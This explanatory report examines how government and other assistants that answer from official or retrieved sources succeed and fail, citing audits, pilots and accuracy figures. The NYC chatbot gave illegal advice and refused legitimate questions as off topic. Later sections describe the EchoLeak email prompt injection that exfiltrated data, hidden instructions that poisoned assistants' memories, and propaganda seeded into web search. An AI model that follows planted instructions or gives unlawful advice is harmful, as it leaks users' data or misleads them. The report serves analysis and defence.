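In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot to help business owners deal with the city government (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). It was supposed to answer from official information. In April 2024, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) that it was misstating local policies and advising companies to break the law. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, when the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot, it told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

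These reports don't establish why the chatbot gave unlawful advice. The relevant rule may have been missing from the pages it searched, or the search may have failed to find it. Without the rule in its context, a model trained to be helpful may agree with the person asking.

The New York City Comptroller's later *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives better clues about some of the chatbot's other failures. Auditors asked the chatbot how a business should dispose of its trash, and it replied that it had no information and that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. It also gave a useful answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

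The chatbot could answer both questions on another attempt, so the documents were probably there all along. The wording of its refusal suggests that some step wrongly classified the questions as off topic, though a failed search could have triggered the same message. The technology office suggested another cause, its continual updates to the data behind the chatbot. Those updates might explain an answer that changes over weeks, but they are less likely to explain why swapping two words changed the answer.

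The audit also illustrates how much a reported error rate depends on who calculates it. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Fifty of the 70 clicked thumbs-down. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which is close to what dividing the 50 complaints by all the questions gives:

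50 / 70 ≈ 71%  
50 / 2,200 ≈ 2.3%

Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to click, which would make 71% too high. The lower figure counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied, including anyone who believed a false answer.

The office also claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated its August figures using the number of questions people asked and got 84.8% to 92.7%. On a separate list of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23. The office compiled that list while looking for problems, so the failure rate for ordinary questions may be lower.

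In January 2026, the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down, partly to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By then, the city had been running it for more than two years, with a warning that its answers might be wrong. VICE later described it as discontinued.

### GOV.UK Chat

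The British government has published much more about how its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, works. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services from over 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes most of the kinds of curation described at the start of this report. The system filters pages by metadata to favour current and authoritative ones, keeps each chunk with its headings, and ranks some types of document above others. Its instructions tell the model to answer only from the guidance, and separate checks screen the question and the reply.

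In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Assessors accepted an answer only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many failed answers were incomplete rather than false.

The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, out of 1,000 such questions it would answer about 792 accurately, give flawed answers to 88 and leave 120 unanswered.

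The corpus was official guidance from the beginning, so better pages probably don't explain the improvement from 76% to 90%. The team credits its own data scientists and newer models. Some of the data scientists' work was curation, such as filtering and ranking, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the models. If the two benchmarks were equally difficult, more than half of the original errors appear to have been avoidable without rewriting the guidance.

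Some early failures came from the form of the documents. In the first pilot, the system left some questions unanswered because the relevant page was too long for it to use, according to CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots*. A person could have found the answer on the page. Splitting pages into sections should largely fix this.

The team could identify such causes because its experts examined the retrieved pages as well as the replies, as Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes. An outside tester can't do this, and neither can an operator that doesn't record what each search returned.

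#### Tests by tax specialists

GOV.UK Chat opened to all users of the government's app in May 2026. That month, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, asked it common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports mixed results. The assistant correctly said that £5,000 of bank interest would not by itself require a tax return. But it also said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. It might, because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

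In another case, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay a winter heating payment. The assistant said no. Repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so the answer would be wrong for a pensioner who also had, for example, £3,000 of rental income. Further down, the reply mentioned the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. The search had probably found the right page, and the mistake was giving a firm answer without asking about other income.

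The Times reported a similar case, which Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* analyses. Someone asked whether they would lose tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant replied that they would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. That conclusion could well have been right, since the limit applies above £100,000. But the reply didn't mention the limit, which the person would exceed if they earned one more pound.

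Better documents can only partly help with this kind of error. An editor could put the threshold in the same sentence as the rule, so that no search returns one without the other. But the page can't show whether the person asking has other income, so the assistant has to recognise that it needs to ask. Before the launch, the team had enabled it to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. In these examples, though, the request looked clear, and the user may not have known that the missing fact was relevant.

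LITRG found lower accuracy than the government's 90%, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both results may be right, because tax questions often depend on personal circumstances, and an average over all topics can hide lower accuracy on one of them.

People may check an assistant's answers less when the information comes from an official source. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in earlier research believed answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. The team responded by explaining the risks before people start using the assistant. A well-chosen corpus can therefore reduce errors while making people more likely to believe those that remain.

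#### Comparing it with other assistants

The Government Digital Service says that its assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but its account of the pilots gives no figures for those assistants. Even with figures, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the corpus, because consumer assistants use different models and many search the web. The best test would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without the corpus. The ODI, a British data institute, has released a set of questions called CitizenQuery-UK that researchers could use for this.

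The pilots also recorded 508 attempts by users to make the assistant produce something inappropriate, and the team reports that all of them failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, zero successes in 508 would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the count excludes any attempts that nobody recognised. Users also made these attempts through their questions. Since outsiders can't write official guidance, the pilots provide little evidence about how the model would react to a planted page.

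Some government tools get much less checking. The Home Office uses one AI tool to search its policies and another to summarise cases when it decides asylum claims. Open Rights Group (2026), a campaign group, found that nobody checks the quality of the text the search tool generates. An absence of reported errors would therefore be very little evidence that this text is accurate. Experts checked only 0.3% of the case summaries produced between April and July. Spot checks of the summaries found a higher error rate than the pilot had.

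### When official records contradict the operator

The US government launched a chatbot at America.gov on September 29, 2026. According to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), it bases its answers on official sources, and Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok assisted in its development. When asked on its first day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot contradicted the president, who had just unveiled it, by replying that official federal assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome.

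The next day, the chatbot answered the same question by saying it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The chatbot still rejected the president's claim that inflation under his predecessor was the worst ever, citing official price data.

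A change in the documents is an unlikely explanation, because the reply no longer discussed the evidence at all. A new instruction or a filter on certain subjects would produce this kind of reply. If that is what happened, the documents determined what the assistant said about the election only while it was allowed to discuss the subject. The facts in the corpus strongly affected its replies on the first day, even against the operator's apparent interests, but the operator had an easier way to change the behaviour than editing old federal records.

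Restricting an assistant to official sources also makes its answers depend on whoever controls those sources. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician, points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both correct and incorrect answers. If one of those agencies published a false claim about vaccines, an assistant restricted to official sources could still retrieve it.

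### Attacks on assistants in use

Attackers can also exploit what an assistant retrieves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searches its user's email as well as the company's files, so anyone who can email the user can add to what it retrieves. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that worked this way. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the user later asked about a related subject, the search could return that email alongside confidential files. The instructions then caused the assistant to put private data in a web address, which the user's software contacted automatically.

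EchoLeak did not require the user to open the email or click anything, and curating the company's files would not have stopped it. Researchers demonstrated the attack on a real product, and no theft is known to have occurred. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers, but outsiders cannot verify this because Microsoft holds the records that would reveal an earlier attack.

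Planted text can also persist in an assistant's stored memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could cause ChatGPT to save false memories about its user, which influenced later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding attempts of this kind in ordinary use. Companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant but also gave the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

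That is good evidence that businesses are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not that they are succeeding. Nobody outside the companies that run the assistants knows how many people clicked the buttons, how often the assistant saved the instruction, or whether it changed a later recommendation. Affected users would have little reason to report a biased recommendation, because it looks much like an unbiased one.

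### Propaganda on the open web

An assistant that searches the web uses a corpus that no operator has curated. A network of sites known as Pravda republishes so much Russian propaganda, in many languages, that some researchers suspect its intended audience is AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and while posing as someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

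Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. They argued that chatbots cite such sites mainly because reliable sources have published little on the subject, not because the network has manipulated the models.

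Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard started from claims that the network had already promoted, and a third of its prompts imitated a user who wanted the false version. Its figure is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate of what an ordinary person would see. Neither study had a sample of real users' questions, so neither shows how many people receive such answers.

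The two explanations are also partly compatible. In the experiments with planted text, an attacker's page was most likely to succeed where few good pages covered the subject. A propaganda network could therefore succeed by finding gaps in coverage, or by inventing stories that reliable sources have not yet had reason to discuss. If gaps are the main problem, publishing accurate pages should help, but a network that can outrank good pages would have to be blocked.

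More recent evidence suggests that publishing accurate information is not always enough to correct chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about those claims. The fact-checks may have ranked too low for the search to return them, or the models may have received them and still answered wrongly. A web publisher can't find out which happened and has no control over either step.
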